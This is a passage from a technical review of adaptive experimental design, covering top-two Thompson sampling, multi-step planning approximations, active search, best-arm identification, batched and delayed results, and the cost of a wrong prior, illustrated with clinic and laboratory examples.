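| 70% | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 1.11 |
| 99% | 25.3 | 1.01 |

Reducing the regret from 11 to 1 per cent above the minimum makes the experiment nine times as long. Qin and Russo prove a bound of the same kind for any number of options. For any $\beta$ of at least one third, a policy can keep the length within $1/(1-\beta)$ times its minimum and the regret within $1/\beta$ times its minimum. With $\beta=1/2$, each is at most twice its minimum.

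A small change to Thompson sampling achieves this. Top-two Thompson sampling, which Russo proposed in 2016, draws from the posteriors as usual to select a leader, then redraws until a different option wins and becomes the challenger. It tests the leader with probability $\beta$ and the challenger otherwise. An option with strong evidence against it rarely becomes the challenger, so the policy evens out the evidence against the leader's competitors. In a simulation with six options and a population of 100 million, lowering $\beta$ from near one greatly shortened the experiment and hardly changed the total regret. Researchers have used this policy, and a close relative called exploration sampling, in field experiments.

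The theory assumes that adopting a better option is worth far more than the experiment costs. Qin and Russo warn against applying it to small populations, expensive experiments or nearly equal options, where it may be better to settle quickly for a good enough option. The theory also lets the experimenter decide when to stop, and they note that there is no comparably exact theory for experiments of a fixed length. An experimenter with forty tests can still simulate top-two sampling with several values of $\beta$, score each run by its successes plus $M$ times the quality of the final choice, and use the value that scores best.

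## How much planning several experiments ahead gains

Researchers agree that the best policy takes the whole remaining budget into account, but they disagree about what to do when a problem is too large for exact backward induction. The experimenter can then either approximate the best policy or use a good one-step rule. The approximation looks further ahead but adds errors, so it can do worse than an accurate one-step rule.

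Reyes and Powell tended to favour one-step rules for laboratories. In their example, looking five experiments ahead produced a tree with $10^{15}$ paths, and they doubted that a laboratory needs this when simple rules work well. Methods that approximate the value of future states had worked well for Powell in resource allocation, but were still unproven in learning problems. Reyes and Powell expected planning several steps ahead to help where a machine has to be set up for a class of experiments, and in some problems with very small budgets. In 2020 they knew of nobody using it for either.

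### Approximating the value of the remaining experiments

Bellman's equation scores an experiment by its immediate reward plus the value of the experiments that remain. The usual approximations keep this form and replace the second part with something cheaper to compute:

$$x^n=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,u+\tilde V_{m-1}(S')\;\big|\;S^n,x\,\big].$$

Here $u$ is the immediate reward, such as a success or minus the cost of a test, and $\tilde V_{m-1}$ replaces the true value. Under terminal utility, the knowledge gradient sets $\tilde V_{m-1}$ to the value of stopping immediately after the result.

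Rollout simulates a simple rule from $S'$ to the end of the budget and averages the outcomes. Lam, Willcox and Wolpert applied it to Bayesian optimisation in 2016. If the averages are exact, rollout does at least as well as the simple rule, but how much better it does depends on the rule. In the clinic whose established treatment has a success rate of 0.7, the knowledge gradient never tries the new treatment because a single success can't change the choice. Rolling out pure exploitation doesn't help, because one success raises the new treatment's estimated success rate only to 0.667, and the simulated clinic goes back to the established treatment. Another simple rule is to give a patient the new treatment if the previous patient got it and recovered, and the established one otherwise. With this rule, rollout starts with the new treatment whenever there are at least 12 patients, compared with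 at least 11 for the exact policy.

Another method fits a formula to the value function. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, Huan and Marzouk (2016) simulate campaigns of random experiments and record the states that occur. For each recorded state with one experiment left, they find the best experiment and its expected value. They then fit a polynomial to these values, using the belief's mean and log variance and the equipment's position as inputs. They use that polynomial to compute values for states with two experiments left, fit another polynomial to those, and repeat this back to the start. Finally, they simulate the resulting policy and refit the polynomials, partly on the states it visits. The computation grows in proportion to the budget instead of exponentially, but each fit relies on the previous one, so errors can build up.

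A third approximation comes from active search, where the aim is to find as many members of a rare class ("hits") as possible. It assumes that all the tests after the next one will take place at the same time, in one batch. The best batch then consists of the candidates with the highest hit probabilities, so with $m$ tests left the score of candidate $x$ is

$$p_x+\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sum of the } m-1 \text{ highest hit probabilities after the result}\big].$$

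For example, suppose many unrelated molecules each have a 0.3 chance of being a hit. Ten others share a fragment, with a 0.2 chance that all ten are hits and a 0.8 chance that none are. With ten tests left, an unrelated molecule scores 3.0. A molecule with the fragment scores $0.2+0.2\times9+0.8\times2.7=4.16$, so the policy tests it first. With one test left, an unrelated molecule scores 0.3 and a molecule with the fragment scores 0.2, so the policy picks an unrelated one.

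*Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) reports that this method explores when the budget is large, shifts to exploitation as the budget runs down, and outperforms the one-step policy. In active search, the one-step policy always tests the most likely hit, which is pure exploitation. The cumulative version of the knowledge gradient also looks only one result ahead, and in the example it would test the fragment first too, with a score of 1.46 against 0.3, so beating pure exploitation is weak evidence for planning further ahead.

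Scenario trees keep the branching structure but make it much smaller. The program draws one or two simulated results for each experiment, instead of following every possible result, and optimises all the choices in the tree together. With two results per experiment and three experiments after the next one, the tree has only 15 choices. The experimenter runs the first experiment and then builds a new tree.

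### A vehicle in search of a leak

Huan and Marzouk tested their method on a problem in which a vehicle measures the concentration of a chemical twice to locate a leak along a line. The vehicle starts 5.5 units to the right of the source's expected position and can move up to 3 units before each measurement. The air is calm until the first measurement, after which the wind carries the chemical 10 units to the right. The score is the information gained about the source, minus 0.1 for each measurement and 0.1 times the square of each distance moved.

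A greedy policy, which considers only the next measurement, usually sends the vehicle left towards the chemical. The wind then blows the chemical past the vehicle, which has to turn round and chase it. The policy that plans both measurements usually moves right at once, giving up information from the first measurement to be in a good place for the second. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the planning policy scored 0.15 on average and the greedy policy 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.02. The ratio of these scores exaggerates the difference because both include the same 0.2 deduction for taking two measurements. Without that deduction, the scores are 0.35 and 0.27.

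In a second version, the vehicle also carries a precise sensor, which it can use only when the variance of the belief about the source, initially 4, is below 3. Huan and Marzouk compared their full policy with the best fixed plan, which moves right immediately. The full policy first moves left, despite a larger penalty, because a good first measurement there may bring the variance below 3. The precise sensor became available in about 55 per cent of runs under this policy, compared with 8 per cent under the fixed plan.

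| Version | Greedy | Fixed plan | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind only | 0.07 | – | 0.15 |
| Wind and precise sensor | – | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Huan and Marzouk designed each version to expose the weakness of one rival, and neither version includes all three policies. In both, the first measurement changes the belief about the source, but it also has effects that a one-step rule ignores. It determines where the vehicle is for the second measurement and, in the second version, which sensor the vehicle can use.

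The method needs reasonable training data. In a test with four measurements, Huan and Marzouk deliberately began with simulations that covered only a small part of the possible moves. The first fitted policy scored −1.20. One round of refitting on the states that policy visited raised the score to 0.65, and later rounds brought it to about 0.7. The method also stored the belief on a grid of points, which becomes impractical with more than one or two unknown quantities.

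Later work handles far larger versions of the problem. In *Sequential Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Infinite Dimensions*, Shen and Chen (2026) train a policy to place several sensors at a time when the unknown is an entire contamination field. The policy learned to track the contaminant from upstream and did better than random placement. That comparison doesn't show how much planning ahead gains, because a good one-step rule should also beat random placement.

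### One-step rules against the exact optimum

The fairest test of a one-step rule is a problem small enough to solve exactly. *Multi-Step Bayesian Optimization for One-Dimensional Feasibility Determination* (2016) solves such a problem, in which an experimenter measures a random curve at chosen points and then says where it lies above a threshold. The reward is the length of the interval classified correctly, minus a penalty for each measurement.

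The exact solution is feasible because the curve is a Markov process. Once the experimenter has measured a point, the curve to its left gives no further information about the curve to its right. Each measurement therefore splits the problem into two independent ones, each described by its length and the values at its two ends. For every cost tried, and for two kinds of random curve, the one-step rule achieved at least 98 per cent of the best possible value. But a guess made without measurements is already right for about half of the interval, so a loss of up to 2 per cent of the total value is a larger share of the value that measurements add.

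With a fixed number of tests $T$, the problem no longer separates as cleanly, because both parts draw on the same tests. The paper therefore computes an upper bound on the best value. Let $V(\lambda)$ be the best value when $\lambda$ is subtracted for each test. A policy that makes exactly $T$ tests is allowed in that problem and has $\lambda T$ subtracted, so its value before deductions is at most $V(\lambda)+\lambda T$. The bound is the minimum of this expression over all values of $\lambda$. For budgets of one to ten tests, the one-step rule came close to the bound, so no policy could have done much better. Part of the reason must be that each measurement gives information only about its own stretch of the curve, which leaves little to coordinate between tests.

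Jacko made a similar comparison for two treatments, in trials of up to 2,400 patients. The exact policy was based on flat priors. Jacko calculated how each rule would perform for four fixed pairs of success rates: 0.1 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares the rules by their regret.

| Rule | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 240 successes with 2,400 patients, the highest of all the rules |
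| Pure exploitation | grows roughly in proportion to the number of patients |
| Knowledge gradient | the lowest of all for rates of 0.1 and 0.3, but poor in general |
| UCB1 | 5 to 10 times that of the exact policy |
| UCB1 with a tuned bonus | 1.2 to 2 times that of the exact policy |

Pure exploitation did badly for all four pairs because it settled on one treatment too early, and fairly often on the worse one. The exact policy had the lowest regret except at rates of 0.1 and 0.3, where the knowledge gradient had less. The exact policy is best on average over the prior, so another policy can do better for a particular pair of rates. Averaged over flat priors, its regret was about 5 successes in a trial of 3,000 patients, whereas equal allocation would lose 500.

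The knowledge gradient depends so much on the success rates because it may never try the better treatment. Suppose the rates are 0.7 and 0.9, and the first patient gets the worse treatment and recovers. The estimate for that treatment rises to 0.667. One success with the other treatment would only raise its estimate to the same value, so the rule assigns no value to testing it until the first estimate falls below two thirds. With a true rate of 0.7, there is a 1 in 7 chance that this never happens, however long the trial lasts. Since the first patient is equally likely to get either treatment, the rule has a 5 per cent chance of never trying the better one. In a trial of 2,400 patients, this alone reduces the number of successes by an average of 24.

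When the treatments' success rates are 0.1 and 0.3, the estimate for the worse treatment soon drops close to 0.1, and a single success is then usually enough to put the better one ahead. The better treatment would be abandoned only if it failed about 17 times before its first success, which has a probability of 0.2 per cent.

Jacko also tested a simple two-stage rule. For the first $2\sqrt{T}$ of $T$ patients, the clinic uses the treatment with fewer failures so far, then switches to pure exploitation. With 2,400 patients, the first stage covers 98 patients. This rule did about as well as UCB1 with a tuned bonus, although Jacko chose the length of the first stage after only a small numerical study. The rule uses the size of the trial but needs no tree or value function. Much of the advantage over pure exploitation therefore comes from exploring for a suitable length of time, which a simple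 rule can do. Jacko warns, however, that some of the rules perform very differently in small trials.

### When greedy choice is provably good, and when nothing fast is

In 2011, Golovin and Krause identified two conditions that together limit how far a greedy policy can fall short of the best one. Let $\Delta(x\mid S)$ be the average amount by which test $x$ would raise the utility in state $S$. The first condition is that the utility is adaptively submodular, meaning that further results, whatever they are, never increase $\Delta$ for any test not yet made. The second is that no test lowers the expected utility. Under both conditions, the greedy policy, which always chooses the test with the largest $\Delta$, achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best policy's expected gain with the same budget.

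The proof compares the greedy policy with the best one at each step. Suppose the experimenter stopped being greedy and ran the best policy's $N$ tests from the current state. This would at least make up the difference between the two policies. By the condition, none of those $N$ tests can add more on average than the largest $\Delta$ available now. The next greedy test therefore closes at least $1/N$ of the gap on average. After $N$ tests, the fraction of the gap that remains is at most

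$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^N<\frac1e\approx0.37 .$$

The earlier problem of finding the true hypothesis among eight satisfies the condition if the utility is the total prior probability of the hypotheses ruled out. A test that divides the surviving hypotheses into two groups with total prior probabilities $a$ and $b$ rules out $2ab/(a+b)$ on average. Results from earlier tests can lower $a$ and $b$ but never raise them, and this average falls when either does.

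The clinic example with the established rate of 0.7 violates the condition under terminal utility. At the start, one test of the new treatment is worth nothing. After a success, the next test is worth 0.033, because a second success has a probability of 2/3 and would raise the estimate to 0.75, so an earlier result has increased the value of a later test. The precise sensor in Huan and Marzouk's problem has the same effect on information gain. Huan and Marzouk note that earlier researchers had used submodularity to find nearly optimal stopping policies for information gain, but only in linear models with normal noise, where the information gained doesn't depend on the results.

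Jiang and colleagues proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time policy for active search, whether or not it plans ahead, can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's expected hits. A polynomial-time policy is one whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) outlines the proof. In the hardest problems, a small secret set of candidates encodes the location of a large "treasure" of hits. A policy that tests the secret set first can collect the treasure. The chance of finding the treasure without testing that set is tiny, as is the chance of getting any information about the set in polynomial time.

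The theorem assumes that the program can learn about the prior only by querying the probability that a given candidate is a hit after a given set of results, which must be smaller than the budget. A chemist who has written down a linear model of molecules knows much more about the prior than these queries would reveal, so the theorem doesn't show that the chemist's problem is this hard. The theorem also describes the worst case, which real collections of molecules may not resemble.

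Two later papers extend the result. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) proves that it still holds when further hits of the same kind are worth less. According to *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021), it holds even when a cheap and perfectly accurate preliminary test is available. Garnett and colleagues had earlier given more direct support for planning by proving that a policy looking a fixed number of steps ahead can do arbitrarily worse than one looking just one step further. Together these results mean that neither one-step rules nor fast approximations are safe in every problem, so the choice between them has to depend on the kind of problem.

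### Set-ups, movement limits and changing costs

One-step rules perform worst when an experiment changes how much of the budget later ones use. Suppose a laboratory has six days left and its machine is set up for cobalt. Each cobalt test takes a day and improves the final design by 0.2 on average. Each iron test also takes a day and improves it by 0.5, but switching the machine to iron takes two days first. (For simplicity, repeated tests do not lose value.) The gain per day from the next test is 0.2 for cobalt and $0.5/3=0.17$ for iron, since the first iron test takes three days including the switch. A laboratory that follows a one-step rule based on this comparison tests cobalt every day, for a total gain of 1.2. Switching at once leaves time for four iron tests and a total gain of 2.0. With only three days left, staying with cobalt is better, because three cobalt tests gain 0.6 and the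 single iron test that would fit gains 0.5.

*Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on such problems. Its method, COPEx, builds scenario trees during the experiment. A neural network trained beforehand supplies the posterior at each point in the tree. A trained policy provides the initial choices, which COPEx then improves within the current limits.

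One of their tests uses the survey in which a participant compares two baskets of goods. Large changes between questions might confuse people, so the survey limits the total number of goods added or removed between questions across the whole survey, and it ends when that limit is reached. The table gives the total information gain.

| Policy | Allowance of 100 | Allowance of 150 | Computing time (seconds) |
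|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx, next question only | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 |
| COPEx, one further question | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 |
| COPEx, three further questions | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained without the allowance | 4.93 | 4.98 | 0.002 |

Looking one question further ahead increased the information gain by 34 per cent with the smaller allowance and 22 per cent with the larger one. Looking three further ahead did no better than looking one, and may have done worse, although the confidence intervals overlap. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors in the approximate posterior accumulate because deeper trees use it more often. Blau and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policy, in the last row, was trained to plan a whole sequence of questions, but for a survey without an allowance. It gained no more information than the version of COPEx that doesn't plan ahead.

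Guo and colleagues also tested COPEx on locating a hidden source, with 30 measurements and a limit on the distance between consecutive ones. The information gain generally rose as COPEx extended its planning to two or three measurements further ahead, then levelled off while the computing time kept growing exponentially. COPEx's lead over methods that did not plan for the distance limit grew as the limit tightened.

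In Guo and colleagues' last experiment, planning ahead helped with a small budget but not with a larger one. The aim was to predict a function across its whole range when measurements cost more in some places than in others and each had to be close to the one before. With enough money for about ten measurements, looking three further ahead gave the smallest errors, looking one ahead came next, and not planning was worst. With enough for about twenty, all three did equally well. Guo and colleagues explain that the spending limit affects a planner looking three measurements ahead only near the end, so most of its choices are the ones it would have made without a limit.

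## Whether adapting to results beats a plan fixed in advance

A fixed plan sets out how to spend the whole budget in advance and ignores the results until the end. The best adaptive policy never has a lower expected utility than the best fixed plan, because a fixed plan is itself a policy, one that doesn't respond to results. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin, 2026) adds an upper limit, which is that no policy can do better than an experimenter who knows the truth from the start. Fixed plans still have practical advantages, because a laboratory can run all its tests at once and analyse them with standard statistics.

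For the clinic with 20 patients, the best fixed plan gives everyone the established treatment. Adapting gains 1.38 successes over that plan, out of a possible 2.03. The possible gain predicts the actual gain poorly. Keshvari and colleagues design sensors together with the policies that operate them, and in their radar example the best design's adaptive value was 2.8 times that of the design with the largest possible gain.

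### When a result changes the next experiment

*Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes, proves that free evidence never lowers expected utility. The proof also explains when adapting helps. Let $x$ be a plan for the remaining tests, $x^*$ the best such plan at present, and $W$ the next result. Then

$$\max_x \mathbb{E}[U(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[U(x^*)\mid W]\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x\mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid W]\big].$$

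The left side is the value of committing to a plan now, and the right side is the value of choosing one after seeing $W$. They are equal exactly when $x^*$ remains a best plan after every possible result, so adapting adds value only if some result would change the remaining experiments.

Sometimes the only decision that can adapt to results is when to stop. In an example from the notes, there are two possible states, and each test either identifies the true one or reveals nothing. Suppose both outcomes of a test are equally likely, a test costs 1, a wrong final decision costs 100, and a decision without tests is wrong with probability 0.4. The best fixed number of tests is five, for an expected cost of 6.25. Stopping as soon as a test identifies the state, with the same maximum of five, lowers the expected cost to 3.19. If the tests were already paid for, stopping early would save nothing.

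### No gain: a linear model with normal noise

Suppose each result is a weighted sum of unknown quantities plus normal noise of known size, and the prior is normal too. Write the weights for each test as a row of a matrix $G$, and let $\Gamma_0$ and $\Gamma_W$ be the covariance matrices of the prior and the noise. Huan and colleagues give the posterior covariance, which describes all the remaining uncertainty, as

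$$\Gamma=\big(G^{\top}\Gamma_W^{-1}G+\Gamma_0^{-1}\big)^{-1}.$$

Test results change the posterior mean, but the posterior covariance depends only on which tests the experimenter ran. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its covariance, so the experimenter can calculate the final entropy for any list of tests before running them. An adaptive policy may follow different lists in different runs, but its average final entropy can't be lower than that of the best list.

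For example, suppose the unknowns are the height and slope of a straight line, each with a prior variance of 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The experimenter can measure the line anywhere between −1 and 1. With six tests, the most informative plan puts three at each end. It reduces the variance of each unknown to 1/7 and gains 2.81 bits, whatever the results are.

The argument fails if the model is not linear or the size of the noise is unknown. It can also fail if the goal is to choose the best option, because that choice depends on the means. With two options, normal beliefs and equal noise, a fixed plan is still best under terminal utility. The knowledge gradient is optimal in this case and always tests the more uncertain option, so the experimenter can write down the whole sequence in advance. With three options, an early result can rule one out, so that its remaining tests can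 go to the other two.

### An exponential gain: finding a threshold

Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point, and 1,023 possible oven settings divide the temperature range into 1,024 equally likely intervals. Each test shows without error whether the material melts at a given setting. An adaptive chemist tests the middle setting, then keeps testing the middle of the range that remains, and after ten tests knows which interval contains the melting point. Ten settings chosen in advance divide the range into only 11 groups of intervals, and the results show which group contains the melting point but not which interval within it.

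| After ten tests | Adaptive | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the right interval | 100% | 1.1% |
| Information gained | 10 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Share of intervals ruled out | 99.9% | 91% |

The gain from adapting depends heavily on the utility. A chemist who only wants to rule out most of the range loses little by fixing the plan, but one who wants to be certain of the interval would have to include all 1,023 settings in a fixed plan. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) uses this classic example to prove that the best fixed plan can need exponentially more tests than the best adaptive one. Golovin and Krause prove a similar result in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), even for utilities whose diminishing returns make greedy choice nearly optimal.

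Adapting helps the chemist because a single oven setting can only separate lower temperatures from higher ones, so the right place for the second test depends on the first result. Halving the possibilities with each test doesn't by itself create this advantage. In the earlier search among eight hypotheses, the experimenter could test any group of them. By numbering the hypotheses in binary, the experimenter could fix three tests in advance, one for each digit, and always find the true one.

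Adapting helps by a limited factor in problems between these extremes. Suppose a laboratory wants crystals of ten proteins, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and it can make 100 attempts. The best fixed plan makes ten attempts on each protein and crystallizes 6.5 proteins on average. Moving on to the next protein after each success raises the average to 8.8. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) proves that for a class of such problems the best policy achieves at most $e/(e-1)$ (about 1.58) times as much as the best fixed plan.

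### Choosing between two options

In best-arm identification, the usual fixed plan is equal allocation, and researchers have asked whether any adaptive design makes it obsolete. They compare designs by their error exponents, the measure also used for the static oracle. A design with twice the exponent needs half as many tests to reach the same very small error probability. The exponent leaves out constant factors, which can matter more than the exponent when the budget is small.

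Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that equal allocation is admissible for two options with yes/no results. This means that no other design has an exponent at least as good for every pair of success rates and better for at least one.

The proof depends on which runs cause errors. If the true rates are 0.5 and 0.3, equal allocation errs mainly in runs where both options seem to succeed about 40 per cent of the time. The options look tied in such runs, so an adaptive design's error probability depends on how it divides the tests at ties. If it favours one option when both appear to succeed at a certain rate, it does worse than an even split for some pair of true rates. A design that never does worse than equal allocation must therefore split evenly at ties, which gives it the same exponent.

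There was little to gain from adapting anyway, because equal allocation comes very close to the best possible exponent for yes/no results, as Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier had reported in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014). By their formula, the shortfall is about 0.02 per cent for rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and about 3 per cent for rates of 0.1 and 0.01. These results concern only the final choice, and an adaptive trial can still treat more of its own patients successfully.

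### Three or more options

With three or more options, equal allocation is no longer admissible if results are normal with equal variance. *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* (Imbens, Qin and Wager, 2025) gives a design that beats it while looking at the results only once before the end. The experimenter tests all $K$ options equally in a first batch, drops the one with the lowest average, and divides the remaining tests equally among the others. If the first batch is slightly larger than a fraction $K/(2(K-1))$ of the budget, the design has a higher exponent than equal allocation on every problem with a single best option. For three options this fraction is 75 per cent.

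The design works because eliminating the best option in the first batch takes more bad luck than failing to pick it under equal allocation. Equal allocation fails if the best option's average falls below that of any one rival, while the first batch eliminates the best option only if its average falls below those of all its rivals. The first batch can therefore use less than the whole budget without making elimination the more likely mistake, and the tests it saves make the final comparison more reliable. With two options, the best has only one rival, so the two conditions are the same and the design saves no tests.

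The table applies their formulas to three options. Equal allocation has an exponent of 1.

| Size of first batch | Two equally good rivals | One close rival, one far behind |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the budget | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 82% of the budget | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The larger batch gives the highest gain that the formulas guarantee for every three-option problem. In the first column it beats the static oracle, which reaches 1.03, because the oracle can't respond to results, even though it knows the means. In the second column the oracle reaches 1.50, and Goldberger has shown that no policy can match the oracle on every problem.

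Eliminating options too early can be worse than not adapting. With eight options, Successive Rejects uses only about 45 per cent of its budget before the first elimination, while the design of Imbens and colleagues requires at least 57 per cent. If the seven inferior options are equally good and results are normally distributed, the probability that Successive Rejects picks the wrong option falls exponentially as the budget grows, but at only 79 per cent of the rate under equal allocation. With yes/no results, Wang and colleagues found that Successive Rejects does slightly worse than equal allocation even with three options, when their success rates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3.

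At moderate budgets, the difference between adaptive and fixed plans is often small. In the earlier example with eight options and 240 tests, Sequential Halving picks the best option 80 per cent of the time, and equal allocation does so about 78 per cent of the time, by a normal approximation. If six of the seven rivals have a success rate of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the figures are about 97 and 95 per cent.

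Imbens and colleagues also tested their design on data that are far from normally distributed. They simulated a fundraising experiment with a control group and three offers to match donations, using results from a real trial of about 50,000 people. Only 2 per cent gave anything, and the average gift was $44. In small samples, the two-batch design and equal allocation performed about equally well, and both often chose wrongly. As the sample grew, the two-batch design's error fell faster than that of equal allocation.

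### A fixed plan that beat adaptive rivals

In *Prior-Dependent Allocations for Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits*, Nguyen, Aouali and colleagues (2024) report experiments in which fixed plans did better than adaptive policies. Their method, prior-informed best-arm identification, uses the prior to set how many tests each option gets, runs them all, and selects the option with the highest posterior mean.

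They propose several ways to set the number of tests for each option. One minimises an upper bound on the error probability, averaged over the prior. With two options, this makes the final beliefs about them equally precise. If the prior standard deviations are 1 and 3, the noise has standard deviation 2 and the budget is ten tests, the less certain option gets about seven and the other gets about three. With three options whose prior means are 1, 1.9 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the method gives the first option few tests because it has about a 1 per cent chance of being better than the third. Another version borrows from classical experimental design and reduces the largest remaining uncertainty.

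Nguyen and colleagues ran every method 10,000 times on several kinds of problem, always with a noise standard deviation of 1.

| Problem | Options | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated options | 10 | Successive Rejects, Sequential Halving, a Bayesian version of Sequential Halving, top-two Thompson sampling |
| Linear model with four unknowns | 30 | Two adaptive methods for linear models |

The version based on experimental design did best overall, closely followed by the one that minimises the error bound. Adding elimination rounds did not improve the method for unrelated options.

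This is consistent with the rule that the best policy is at least as good as the best fixed plan, because none of the adaptive methods in the comparison was the best policy. Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving don't use the prior, which was very informative here. Its standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so it held as much information as 100 tests of the most certain option and four tests of the least certain one. The Bayesian version of Sequential Halving does use the prior, but its theory assumes that the experimenter is equally uncertain about every option.

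An experimenter can also improve on any such plan by adapting it. After each result, they can compute the best fixed plan for the remaining tests and switch to it if it is better than the old one. By the inequality above, this never lowers expected utility if the computation is exact. Nguyen and colleagues' third version is partly adaptive. It starts with a short run of Thompson sampling and uses the choices made in that run to set the remaining numbers. On problems where options share hidden effects, it performed better than all the rival methods. The rival elimination methods did not use the links between options, so their worse results there are weak evidence about the value of adapting.

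The analysis also suggests why large differences in exponents may matter little on average. For a fixed problem the error probability falls exponentially, but averaged over a normal prior it falls only about as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. With $N$ tests, an experimenter can't reliably separate options whose means differ by less than about $1/\sqrt N$, and the probability of such near-ties under the prior is of the same order. Near-ties cause most of the remaining errors, and choosing wrongly between nearly equal options reduces terminal utility only slightly.

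### Results that arrive in batches

Many laboratories run several tests in parallel and see the results together. The chemist looking for a melting point can then adapt only between rounds. A round of $m$ tests divides the remaining range into $m+1$ parts, so the gain from a given number of rounds is easy to calculate.

| Rounds | Intervals that ten tests can separate | Tests needed to separate 1,024 intervals |
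|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 36 | 62 |
| 5 | 243 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |

With only ten tests, two rounds are much worse than ten. But if the chemist can run more tests, looking at the results once reduces the number needed from 1,023 to 62. Five rounds need five more tests than ten rounds, so if each round takes a week, five rounds are better whenever saving five weeks is worth the extra tests.

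A single look at the results also captures most of the gain in Cheng's two-stage trial with 200 patients. The expected number of successes is 100 under any fixed plan, 127.3 under the best two-stage design and 133.3 with perfect knowledge. The two-stage design therefore achieves at least 82 per cent of the gain possible from any adaptive policy.

*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives a general guarantee for utilities with diminishing returns. With $n$ possible tests and a budget of $k$, a policy needs on the order of $\log n\times\log k$ rounds to achieve nearly 63 per cent of the value of the best fully sequential policy, which is almost the guarantee for a greedy policy that uses each result to choose the next test. For the chemist with 100,000 molecules and 50 tests, the product of the natural logarithms is about 45, so the theorem guarantees hardly any saving in rounds.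 With 5,000 tests the product is about 98, and the saving could be large, depending on the constant.

### Delay, drift and statistical inference

Delayed results have much the same effect as batches, because the experimenter has to choose the next tests before seeing the results of the last ones. In Berry's example with 200 patients, a fixed plan would have an average success rate of 0.5. A delay of half the trial lowers the best policy's rate from 0.745 to 0.620, so about half of its gain over the fixed plan remains. While waiting, an experimenter can run tests that will be useful whatever the missing results turn out to be.

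Drift can make an adaptive experiment misleading. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but the patients in the second half of a trial are healthier, so the success rate of both treatments rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In the first half, 50 patients get treatment A and 50 get treatment B. A looks better by chance, so in the second half 90 patients get A and 10 get B. The expected success rates over the whole trial are 0.53 for A and 0.43 for B.

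The usual remedy is to compare treatments only within the same period. Here that removes the false difference, but the second comparison then depends on only ten patients who received B. The two-batch design of Imbens and colleagues gives some protection because the options that survive the first batch receive equal numbers of tests in both batches, so a drift that affects all options equally does not favour any survivor. No such correction is enough if the drift changes which option is best, because an option that has been dropped is no longer tested and any improvement in it goes undetected.

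Adapting to results makes statistical inference harder because the results determine how much data each option gets. Suppose an experimenter tests an option with a true success rate of 0.5 and tests it a second time only if the first test succeeds. The observed success rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. Ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests assume that the results did not affect how much data was collected.

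A Bayesian can reply that the posterior needs no correction, since the reason for choosing a test adds no information beyond the results already observed. This won't satisfy a regulator who does not accept the prior. Another remedy is to keep some randomness in every choice and record the probabilities. If an option had a 20 per cent chance of being tested at some point, the analyst counts the result of that test five times, which removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Hadad and colleagues published confidence intervals in 2021 that build on this weighting. Weighting cannot correct for a design that gives an option no chance of further tests, as elimination does. Imbens and colleagues leave open how to calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the option their design selects is not the best.

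## What happens when the prior or the model is wrong

Bayesian policies do best on average over a prior, while worst-case guarantees hold whatever the truth is. The choice between them matters less with thousands of experiments, because the results outweigh most priors. After a handful of experiments, most of what the experimenter believes still comes from the prior, so both the benefit of a good prior and the harm from a bad one are greatest when the budget is small.

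Suppose the clinic in the running example has three patients and a pessimistic Beta(1,3) prior for the new treatment. The prior puts the new treatment's expected success rate at 0.25, against 0.55 for the established treatment. Under this prior, trying the new treatment first would give 1.35 expected successes, because even after a success the estimate would rise only to 0.40, too low to justify a second try. Using the established treatment throughout gives 1.65, so the best policy never tries the new one. If the new treatment's true success rate is 0.9, giving it to all three patients would have produced 2.70 expected successes. The clinic therefore loses 1.05 expected successes, and it never discovers the mistake because it has no results for the new treatment.

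A somewhat larger budget doesn't help. Under this prior, knowing the new treatment's true rate would add only 0.010 successes per patient on average, while trying the treatment once loses 0.30 successes on average, so the best policy never tries it on any budget of up to 30 patients. If the true rate is 0.9, this policy loses an average of 10.5 successes over 30 patients.

Optimism is easier to correct than pessimism, because a pessimistic clinic collects no results that could correct its estimate. A clinic with a flat prior tries the new treatment on its first patient. If the true rate is 0.2, this clinic loses 0.43 successes on average over three patients, but the failures lower its estimate and it soon stops using the treatment.

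### How much a wrong prior can cost

Jacko notes that the prior for a trial may come from historical data or expert opinion, and that its weight may change as the trial goes on. Two reasonable sources can give different priors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. For the flat prior and Beta(1,3), the difference is largest for the event that the new treatment's rate is below about 0.42. The flat prior gives this event a 42 per cent chance and Beta(1,3) gives it 81 per cent, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.385.

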